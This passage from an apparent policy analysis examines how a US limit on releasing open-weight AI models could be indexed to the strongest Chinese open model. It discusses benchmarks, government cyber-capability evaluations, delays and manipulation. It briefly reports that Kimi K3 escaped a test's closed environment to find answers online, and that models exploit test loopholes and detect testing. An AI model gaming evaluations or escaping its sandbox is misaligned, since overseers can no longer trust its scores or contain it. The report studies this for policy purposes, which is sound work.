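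Reuters describes a request, which has no legal force, unlike a shutter control order. Such an order could not have reached everyone, and it would have applied to fewer than a quarter of licences if the tiers were still divided as they were in 2023.

Foreign supply continued. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* carried a picture of a burning port on the Gulf of Oman, made from European satellite data on 13 March, while Planet was withholding its own images. But news organisations told reporters that losing Planet's images could seriously hamper their work. A restriction can evidently still matter when foreign images exist, at least to users who depend on one supplier. An army with its own satellites, or the money to buy from several foreign companies, would have been affected much less. Planet was restoring its Middle East service by early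 July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Satellite imaging and AI are advancing abroad at similar speeds, and the rule shows that officials can make routine comparisons in days if they keep a list of foreign products up to date. However, NOAA already licensed every private imaging satellite before it introduced the tiers, but an AI version would first need a new licensing system.

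Satellite images are also easier to compare than AI models. A picture sharp enough to show a customer which aircraft are on a runway shows an enemy the same thing, so whether two image products are market substitutes is a fair test of whether they are equally dangerous. The test doesn't work for AI models, because two models can do the same office work equally well and still differ in how dangerous they are.

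The comparison with AI models is weakest on what happens after a mistake. Planet stopped distributing images of a war zone and started again about three months later. Customers kept the pictures they had already bought, but a month-old photograph of ships in port is of little use to anyone who wants to attack them. A model downloaded a month ago, however, can still do everything it could on the first day. In this respect a satellite company is more like a company that hosts an AI model, because it keeps control of the satellite. A company that publishes weights gives up that control, since everyone who downloads them has a working copy of the model.

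Tier 3 depends on that control. NOAA lets a company operate a satellite with new abilities but temporarily restricts some of its images, and the government uses that time to learn how to protect itself. The developer of an open-weight model can't publish the weights and hold back the dangerous part for a year, so any waiting period would have to come before release. Three years would also be a very long wait in AI. If open models trail by seven months or less, a rival could release a comparable model before even a one-year condition expired.

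## How can the strongest rival model be identified and measured?

NOAA can compare the resolution of satellite images in minutes because companies advertise it in metres, but AI developers advertise dozens of test scores, often on tests they picked themselves. To set an indexed limit, officials would have to decide which Chinese models count as published, which tests to give them, how much computing power to allow for each test and how much error to accept. During 2026, estimates of how far leading Chinese open models trailed the best American closed ones ranged from two to eight months, depending on such choices.

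### Which models count as published

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, but at first people could use it only through services that ran it for them. The company published the weights, which total 1.56 terabytes, on 27 July (Willison, 2026). It launched an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published those weights on 4 November. Between those dates "open-weight" described only an intention, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and outsiders could not check the company's figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts such models in a separate category, "weights promised, not shipped".

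An index should leave out models whose weights a company has promised but not yet released. Attackers don't have those weights yet, and the company can delay the release, cancel it or publish a different version from the one it hosted.

Licences are a smaller problem. Companies that sell access to AI models and have revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot to use Kimi K3 commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. A lawyer could argue that a model with such terms was not "published" under the AI Diffusion Rule. But criminals are unlikely to obey the licence, so a rule based on marginal risk should count any model that people can download.

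### Training computation

The AI Diffusion Rule set its fixed threshold at 10^26 training operations. Engineers often estimate the number as:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion per token. Amazon would have needed to train it on about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, probably far more than it used. Ergo is therefore likely well under the threshold, although its general test scores match those of Claude Fable 5, one of the two models the Commerce Department restricted in June.

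The formula covers only the first stage of training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more later-stage training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Outsiders can't calculate the total without the company's records, so they can only guess how far apart the leading Chinese and American models are in training computation.

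Exact figures for computation could mislead too. The Decoder reported Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3's design gets 2.5 times more intelligence from each unit of computation. If so, 4 × 10^25 operations would now achieve what once took 10^26, and a limit based on computation would not account for the improvement.

### Combined indices

An index combines many tests into one number, but tests become too easy as models improve. SemiAnalysis had to divide its comparison of open and closed models into eras because the benchmarks that separated the leaders in 2023 are of little use now.

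Several index makers deal with this by borrowing item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, uses a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

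odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of completing the task. If its ability is 400 points higher than the difficulty, its odds of success are ten to one, or about 91 per cent.

Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or about four months of progress. Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on the same index on 1 September, and estimated a lag of 4.4 months from separate data on how long a task each model can complete. The gap shrinks when an open developer releases a strong model and grows again when a closed developer responds.

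The most recent comparison is from 3 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score.

| Model | Score | Closed model that got there first | Gap on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (American, closed) | 368 | – | – |
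| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

On this measure, the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one. A limit set at the Chinese level would not have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, or even a model 14 points stronger. It would have restrained only a company that wanted to publish a model close to the best closed ones.

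The gap in days also depends on when the count starts and stops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Counting from its launch on Moonshot's own services instead gives 52 days. By December the gap had grown to 93 days only because time had passed.

A single score can hide differences among the tests behind it. In June, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) extended a trend line through Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. Dborin then did the same for 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average gap had stayed just under five months throughout. Much of the progress on the main index had come from coding. Raschka published on the predicted day, when the gap on a related index was still three months.

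### Tests of one dangerous skill

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability in two ways. It gives them 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to expert level. It also has them carry out a long attack without help on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the July estimate of four to seven months. Both ends of the range come from the same Chinese model, GLM-5.2, each on a different kind of test. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, and CAISI (2026) reports two more comparisons.

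| Yardstick for GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | American model at a similar level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

AISI considers its network results the weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. The results also don't show whether a model gets stuck because it doesn't know how to break into the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan. The attacker is stuck either way, but giving the model better software for keeping notes might fix the second problem.

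In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 was the other model in the Commerce Department's June order, and an open Chinese model had matched it on these tests about five months later. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The institute concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held since July, while the hacking ability of models that anyone could download had risen.

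None of these hacking figures compares Chinese open models with American open ones, the comparison most relevant to a company like Amazon. Officials would have to test Ergo themselves.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 Kimi K3 looked close to the best American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it came third on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Just Security described it as leading a group of Chinese models with sophisticated coding abilities. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claimed less than some of the press coverage, saying that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

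A week after the launch, the British and American governments published a much less favorable result for Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into an attack. It gets credit for milestones that range from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running code of its choice, which would let an attacker take over the target.

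The second test was a range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts and could process up to 100 million tokens in each.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that let the model run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
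| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) reports the 76 per cent average in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and The Decoder reports GLM-5.2's zero. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

The samples are small, but some of the differences are too large to be luck. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, which puts its true success rate at no more than about 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, far below the American average of 49 per cent. The network attempts are much weaker evidence. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to 45 per cent, and six in ten with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent, so the two ranges overlap.

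The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which normally block many requests for help with hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski list this as a caveat, since ordinary customers could not have used the models in that state. But it is the right way to test the American models for an indexed limit, because published weights would not keep those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

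A more serious weakness is that Kimi K3's overall hacking score rested on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The testers blamed how the model was hosted, since its weights were not yet public. All 41 flaws are in one browser engine, so a model unusually bad at browser engines would look bad at hacking in general. The simulated network had no defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the completed attack shows only that Kimi K3 could break into small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it a way in.

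Even with these caveats, the choice between the two measures would have determined what American companies could publish that summer. Kimi K3 outranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the general index, so a limit based on that index would have let OpenAI publish GPT-5.5's weights. But AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, so a limit based on hacking would probably have stopped the release. The same thing could have happened in November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, although Moonshot said its model was still behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws.

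Officials also can't estimate a model's hacking ability by subtracting a fixed amount from its general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the American models in hacking than overall, while Kimi K3 was closer overall than in hacking.

### Effort, price and margins of error

Most models do better when they can reason for longer. Artificial Analysis's Progress Index shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. Kimi K3 launched with maximum effort as its default. In the blog post *On Kimi K3*, thezvi noted that the model typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol in similar tests, and estimated that it was at least four months behind the closed models and probably six.

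A limit on tokens has the opposite effect, since a model that needs more tokens for each step runs out sooner. AISI acknowledged that its July tests probably underestimated open models slightly because it had not adapted its methods to them. Underrating the reference model is safer than underrating the American model that a company wants to release. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as their developers deploy them, with fallbacks that can hand a request to another model. The scores may therefore understate what someone could do with the weights alone.

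Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out price. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one full attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98^71, or about 76 per cent. In practice a model may get stuck at the same place every time, so the advantage of repeated attempts is probably smaller. Officials would still have to choose whether to compare models at the same token limit or at the same cost.

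They would also need a rule for close results. Suppose tests put the Chinese reference model at 70, give or take 5, and an American model at 68, give or take 4, both with 95 per cent confidence. The American model's score is under the limit, but the 2-point difference has its own margin of error of √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is a 27 per cent chance that the American model is stronger.

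A cautious rule would compare the top of the American range, 72, with the bottom of the Chinese range, 65, and send the American model to review. A permissive rule would release any model that the tests had not proved to be stronger than its rival. Under the permissive rule, less precise tests would lead to more releases, because a wide margin of error makes it hard to prove that a model is stronger.

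### Abilities that change after release

Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how far a published model can be from its limits. The company has an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
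| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of the version it released because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-powered hacking. Removing the material lowered the score by less than ten points, and the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

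Officials would have to choose between 81 per cent, the score of the model people can download, and something nearer 90.5, which a capable group might restore with more training. Because Moonshot filtered the data late, when it retrained Kimi K3, the lost skill may be fairly easy to recover. But if officials assumed that attackers had already recovered it, they would raise the limit for American companies because of an ability that Moonshot had tried to withhold. The lower figure is safer, at least until someone shows that the model can reach the higher one.

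The jump from 33.3 per cent is a bigger problem for an index. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, and anyone could download Kimi K3 from 27 July. A test that summer would have measured what Kimi K3 could do at the time, but by the autumn a group with enough computers and expertise might have trained the same weights to be far better at hacking. Although few groups have Moonshot's resources, a single test on the day of release is a poor guide to what a model can become, and the same is true for an American model that passes under the limit.

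The table also shows that there may be no single strongest rival. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on general ability in December, but by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's model was better at exploiting flaws. A rule that compared models on one danger at a time might need a different reference model for each danger.

### Tests that no longer separate models

Tests that are too easy are useless for an index. If a task's difficulty is 800 points below a Chinese model's ability and 1,200 points below an American model's, the formula given earlier predicts that the Chinese model will succeed 99 per cent of the time and the American one 99.9 per cent. On 100 such tasks, the expected difference is about one answer, although the American model's odds of solving a harder task are ten times as high. Officials who relied on the easy test would conclude that the models were equally capable and allow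 the stronger one to be released.

A test can also be too hard to show progress. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both scored zero on the last milestone of ExploitBench, though Kimi K3 was clearly better at the earlier ones. Zeros can go out of date quickly too. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a later model in the same series as GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Firefox is a different target from V8. The fixes show an attacker where to look, but ExploitBench also gives the model the flaw to attack.

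Testers therefore have to keep replacing their tests. AISI moved to harder ranges for Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example. Each change makes new results harder to compare with old ones. But if the law named specific benchmarks for an indexed rule, every serious model would soon be able to pass them.

Developers also train their models to do well on well-known tests, even when they are not trying to influence a foreign government's limits. According to the blog post on Kimi K3, the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Secret test questions help because developers cannot train on them, but they help less if the model cheats. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test's closed environment in August and found the answers online. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests and recognise when they are being tested. If officials had used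 Kimi K3's inflated score as their reference, the limit would have risen for every American company.

### The US government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI is the obvious office to run an index, since it already compares Chinese and American models. By Just Security's count, it published five reports on Chinese open models between January 2025 and August 2026. In the first of its DeepSeek evaluations (CAISI, 2025), one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That finding matters for safety, but it would not determine an indexed limit, which depends on what a model can do.

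The report on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, is closer to what an index needs. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. A release limit based on hacking ability would hardly have changed, even though a different company now had the strongest Chinese model.

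CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in the spring of 2026. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and kept two of them from developers, including one its own staff had built. AISI found the same model only five months behind on short hacking tasks. Both estimates could be right, since CAISI's covers general ability and AISI's covers a single skill. None of CAISI's benchmarks directly measures help with biological weapons, so an index for that danger would have to be built almost from scratch.

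The Just Security article mainly criticizes the testing as slow and sporadic. Its author, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release and the Commerce Department then hold the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week from launch to publication, while the GLM-5.2 assessment took a month, including nine days between completion and publication. The article proposes regular joint tests with allied governments and a budget of $60 million a year for CAISI.

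The same article proposes using the tests as evidence for restricting Chinese models and calls for the United States to "go on offense" against their developers. An office with that task would be in an awkward position under an index. Reports that Chinese models are weak would support the claim that American policy is working, but they would also tighten the limit on American companies, giving those companies a strong reason to dispute the reports.

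Those companies would find it hard to check the results. The Kimi K3 assessment does not name the American models behind its averages, and some of CAISI's benchmarks are private. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the tests, but it also means that a company that misses the limit by two points cannot repeat the measurement. CAISI could let an independent laboratory rerun the private tests without publishing the questions.

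## How does delay change what an indexed limit allows?

Even an accurate test describes a Chinese model that already exists, and American developers keep improving their own models while officials run the test and decide what to do about it. Four delays separate the day an American company first reaches some level of capability from the day an American company can publish an open model at that level:

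- The capability lag lasts until a Chinese developer matches the American model and publishes the weights.
- Testing time lasts until officials have a result they are willing to use.
- Determination time lasts until they turn that result into a new legal limit.
- Build time lasts until an American developer has a model ready to publish under the new limit.

US officials directly control only the testing and the determination. Build time can be close to zero for a company that already has a stronger closed model, but a company that has to train a new model may need months.

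### How far behind the limit falls

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the rise is steady, a limit based on old information trails the best American model by:

gap in points = 14 × (months of delay) / 12

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. At 14 points a year, that makes the gap about 8 points. If testing and determination take another six months, the total delay is 13 months and the gap is about 15 points. The six months is an assumption, slightly less than the time Commerce took on the claim about Chinese etching tools.

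The gap also depends on how often officials update the limit. The limit stays fixed between updates while American models improve, so the gap is widest just before each update. The table gives the gap in points for lags of seven and nine months.

| Updates | 7-month lag, just after an update | 7-month lag, just before the next | 9-month lag, just after an update | 9-month lag, just before the next |
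|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15.2 | 16.3 | 17.5 | 18.7 |
| Half-yearly | 15.2 | 22.2 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| Yearly | 15.2 | 29.2 | 17.5 | 31.5 |

Every row assumes that officials base each update on the best Chinese model from six months earlier, so with monthly updates they would have several assessments under way at once. Two extra months of Chinese lag add 2.3 points to the gap, while switching from monthly to yearly updates adds as much as 13 points. The government's timetable can therefore matter much more than how far behind the Chinese developers are.

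Scores from the summer of 2026 roughly match the formula. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a limit with a six-month delay would have been based on the company's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, and the best American model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. The limit would have been 14 points below the best American model and 9 points below Kimi K3, which anyone could download.

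Such a limit would not have restricted every American developer, since NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra scored only 143.1 in June. But the delay could have reversed the result for Amazon Ergo, whose general scores match those of Fable 5. A limit at the current Chinese level would have allowed Ergo in December. A limit six months out of date would probably have blocked it or required a review, because no Chinese model that Epoch had rated by early June, open or closed, scored above 154.

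The formula is only a rough guide, because the Chinese lag has varied from four months to 14. That range puts the gap at about 5 to 16 points before any official delay. The seven-month average also includes Chinese models with unpublished weights. Developers release models in steps, as scaling01 notes, so the measured lag depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it or below it. This may help explain why Epoch AI puts open models 8 points but only four months behind closed ones since January, although 8 points should take nearly seven months at the usual rate. The effect of official delay is easier to estimate. At 14 points a year, six months of testing and deliberation add 7 points to the gap, whatever the Chinese lag is.

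### How long government testing takes

CAISI's published assessments show that testing a new Chinese model need not take anything like six months.

| Model | Released | CAISI's result published | Time taken | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Hacking, software, science, mathematics |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 days | The same, plus abstract reasoning |
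| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Mid-July 2026 | About a month | General ability, hacking, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Hacking only |

At the usual rate of progress, even the 36 days account for less than 1.5 points. However, no company's right to publish depended on these results, so CAISI didn't have to defend them against a developer's lawyers or another department's objections. Most of the delay in the old foreign availability cases came from gathering evidence and from such disputes.

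The tests were also narrower than a release limit would need. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes sensitive biology questions, but it checked only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would probably take longer. Britain's AISI wrote in July that it planned to run its usual set of hacking tests on Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published the weights.

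The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers volunteer their most capable models for government testing for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A draft that President Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of his advisers considered too long, according to CIO Dive. Both periods are maximums, and nobody has published how long the reviews actually take. If an American open model needed a review before release, it would lose 1.2 points to a 30-day review and 3.5 points to a 90-day one.

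CAISI probably could not keep up its pace. By November 2026 the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. An indexed limit that could rise only when the office published a result would have stopped rising too, and would have fallen behind the American frontier by more than a point a month.

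### Limits that rise too late or too soon

A limit that rises too late keeps American open models behind ones that anyone can download. In the July example, a business that wanted the best open model would have had to choose a Chinese one until officials raised the limit. Raising it later corrects the mistake, except for any customers American companies lost in the meantime.

The delay adds little security. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. That period ends when the Chinese weights come out, so holding back an equivalent American model does little to prolong it.

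A limit that rises too soon can let American companies publish dangerous models before anyone has studied them. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch's index in June, and Kimi K3 scored 157.3 a month later, a gain that takes the American frontier about four and a half months. Epoch's margins of error for the two models don't overlap, so the jump was probably real. If the limit had followed the index automatically, it would have risen by 5 points on 27 July, and American companies could have published any model up to the new level. By then, UK AISI and CAISI had released preliminary hacking results, with a wide margin of error, and nothing on biology.

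Public leaderboard results came even faster. The day after Kimi K3's launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). This result is useful to customers but provides almost no evidence about how dangerous the model is.

### An overrated reference model

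The worst case is a reference model that looks stronger in its first tests than it is, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. A week after the release, CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A six-month error corresponds to 7 points on Epoch's trend. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means Opus had about three times the odds of solving a given task.

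If an automatic limit had used DeepSeek's figures, Anthropic would have had a week in which it was free to publish the weights of Opus 4.6. CAISI's result would have lowered the limit too late to prevent a release during that week. Z.ai was similarly optimistic about GLM-5.2. It placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

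Government testers can overrate a model too, and frequent updates give them more chances to do so. Suppose each update has an independent 5 per cent chance of setting the limit dangerously high. The chance of at least one such error in a year is then 5 per cent with yearly updates, about 10 per cent with half-yearly updates and about 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²) with monthly updates. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of infrequent updates, because a mistaken yearly limit could stay in force for longer and give more companies time to use it. But even a short-lived mistake becomes permanent if one company releases a model under it.

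By comparison, holding every increase for five weeks, about as long as CAISI's slowest assessment in the table took, would lower the limit by only about 1.3 points. That wait would have given CAISI time to correct both developers' claims before any American company could rely on them.

### Automatic updates and official decisions

An automatic rule would raise the limit by formula whenever a new Chinese model got a higher score, which would remove most of the determination time. With a seven-month lag and one month of testing, the limit just after an update would be about 9 points behind the American frontier instead of 15. Officials could not leave the limit unchanged for years, as they did with the computer limits, but they also could not pause an increase because a score looked suspicious or because nobody had tested the new model's knowledge of biology.

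Some automatic rules need no test scores. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies automate their AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The proposal is not about publishing weights, but a release rule could work the same way. Such a rule would keep American open models about 10 points behind the frontier, and a company could work out its release date from a calendar. However, it would let the company publish a dangerous model on that date even if no rival had released anything similar, so the argument from foreign supply would no longer support the rule. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure AI capabilities and use the results to adjust a different set of limits, on how companies divide up their computing power.

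When officials decide each increase, they can weigh the danger as well as the score. They could have accepted that Kimi K3 was a strong general model and still refused to raise the limit until they had better evidence. But this leaves developers unsure what limit will apply when they finish building a model. Moonshot took about three months to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. If a company needs six months to build a new model, the American frontier will rise by about 7 points in that time, and so will the limit if it keeps pace.

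Under an automatic rule, the company can aim 7 points above today's limit and expect to publish on schedule. This is still risky because the Chinese lag varies so much. If the limit is 7 points lower than expected, the company must hold a finished model for another six months. When increases depend on officials, a cautious company will build to today's limit because it can't tell when the next increase will come. By the time the model is ready, it may be 22 points behind the frontier, 15 because the limit was out of date and 7 because the model took time to build.

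American companies already have some experience of planning around official discretion. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access one partner at a time, according to the Chinese news article *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Five Democratic senators then complained that companies needed clear rules instead of changing orders from the White House.

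The voluntary framework that followed in August has not made planning much easier for outsiders. The executive order classifies the hacking benchmark and lets the director of the NSA decide which models are capable enough to be covered. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when the tests were ready, a White House official did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results. The administration later declined to give a nonprofit key documents it had sued for, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

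The order lets a developer ask during development whether a model will be covered. An indexed limit could allow this too, but the answer would hold only until the limit was next updated. A company that asked in January and finished its model in July would still have to guess what Chinese developers would publish in between and how soon American officials would act on it.

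## Can a rival or a company move the limit on purpose?

Under an index, what Chinese companies publish would change what American companies may release. Chinese companies and their government could therefore publish, withhold or alter models partly to move the limit, and American developers would have to guess what they will publish next. No index exists yet, so there are no attempts at manipulation to study. The evidence so far concerns why Chinese developers publish or withhold models now, and whether an index would give them new reasons.

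### Publishing to loosen American limits

Beijing could encourage a Chinese company to publish a strong model so that the American limit rises. If American companies then published equally strong models, Chinese engineers could study their design and run them without depending on an American supplier. Those releases might also hurt American companies that sell access to closed models. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) list undermining those companies' revenue among five explanations for Chinese open releases in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*. Free American models would add to the pressure on that revenue.

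But the Chinese company would also face new American competitors at its own level. And if the leading American companies preferred to keep selling hosted access, Beijing would gain little.

Chinese developers already have enough reasons to publish. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open release makes up for a shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their chips to them. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. A Z.ai executive said that open models make a company famous, and that American customers would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company they had no reason to trust. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, writes in *Two Loops* (2026) that it is still unclear whether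 China chose openness as a strategy or adapted to necessity.

The timing of one release does look deliberate. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, and Lawfare argued that this was no coincidence. But Lawfare described it as a move to attract customers who feared losing access to American models, which is different from trying to change American rules.

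Strong Chinese releases already affect the American debate. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quoted David Sacks warning against "bureaucratic controls". Under an index, such a release would also have a legal effect.

### Withholding the best models

Under a ceiling, a rival could gain more by choosing when to publish. Suppose a Chinese company has published a model at 70 and kept one at 80 private. An American company that also has a model at 80 has to wait to release it. When the Chinese company publishes its model at 80, it has that part of the open market to itself while American officials test the model and raise the limit. If they take two months, the Chinese company gets a two-month lead with every release, however good the American models are. A safe harbour would make this less profitable, because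 the American company could submit its model for review at any time.

The strategy also fails if another Chinese company publishes first. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba could keep the limit low for long only if they all held back, and because they compete with one another, the government would probably have to make them.

Some Chinese companies do keep strong models closed. Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance has not published its Doubao models, and that Alibaba published most of its Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max for paying users of its hosted service. They cite Chinese press reports that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about revenue from hosted access. This ordinary commercial decision would have held down an American limit as effectively as a deliberate plan to do so.

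### Inflated scores and partial releases

A rival would give up much less by inflating a model's test results than by publishing a stronger model. If officials believed the results, American companies could publish models stronger than any available Chinese one. Beijing could then use those models without giving away anything of its own, and criminals could use them too.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks already makes them appear closer to American developers than they are, and that they need this to win attention and brand recognition. However, Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 trailed the two best American models, which a company that wanted to exaggerate would be unlikely to do. Officials could prevent most of this kind of manipulation by ignoring developers' own scores.

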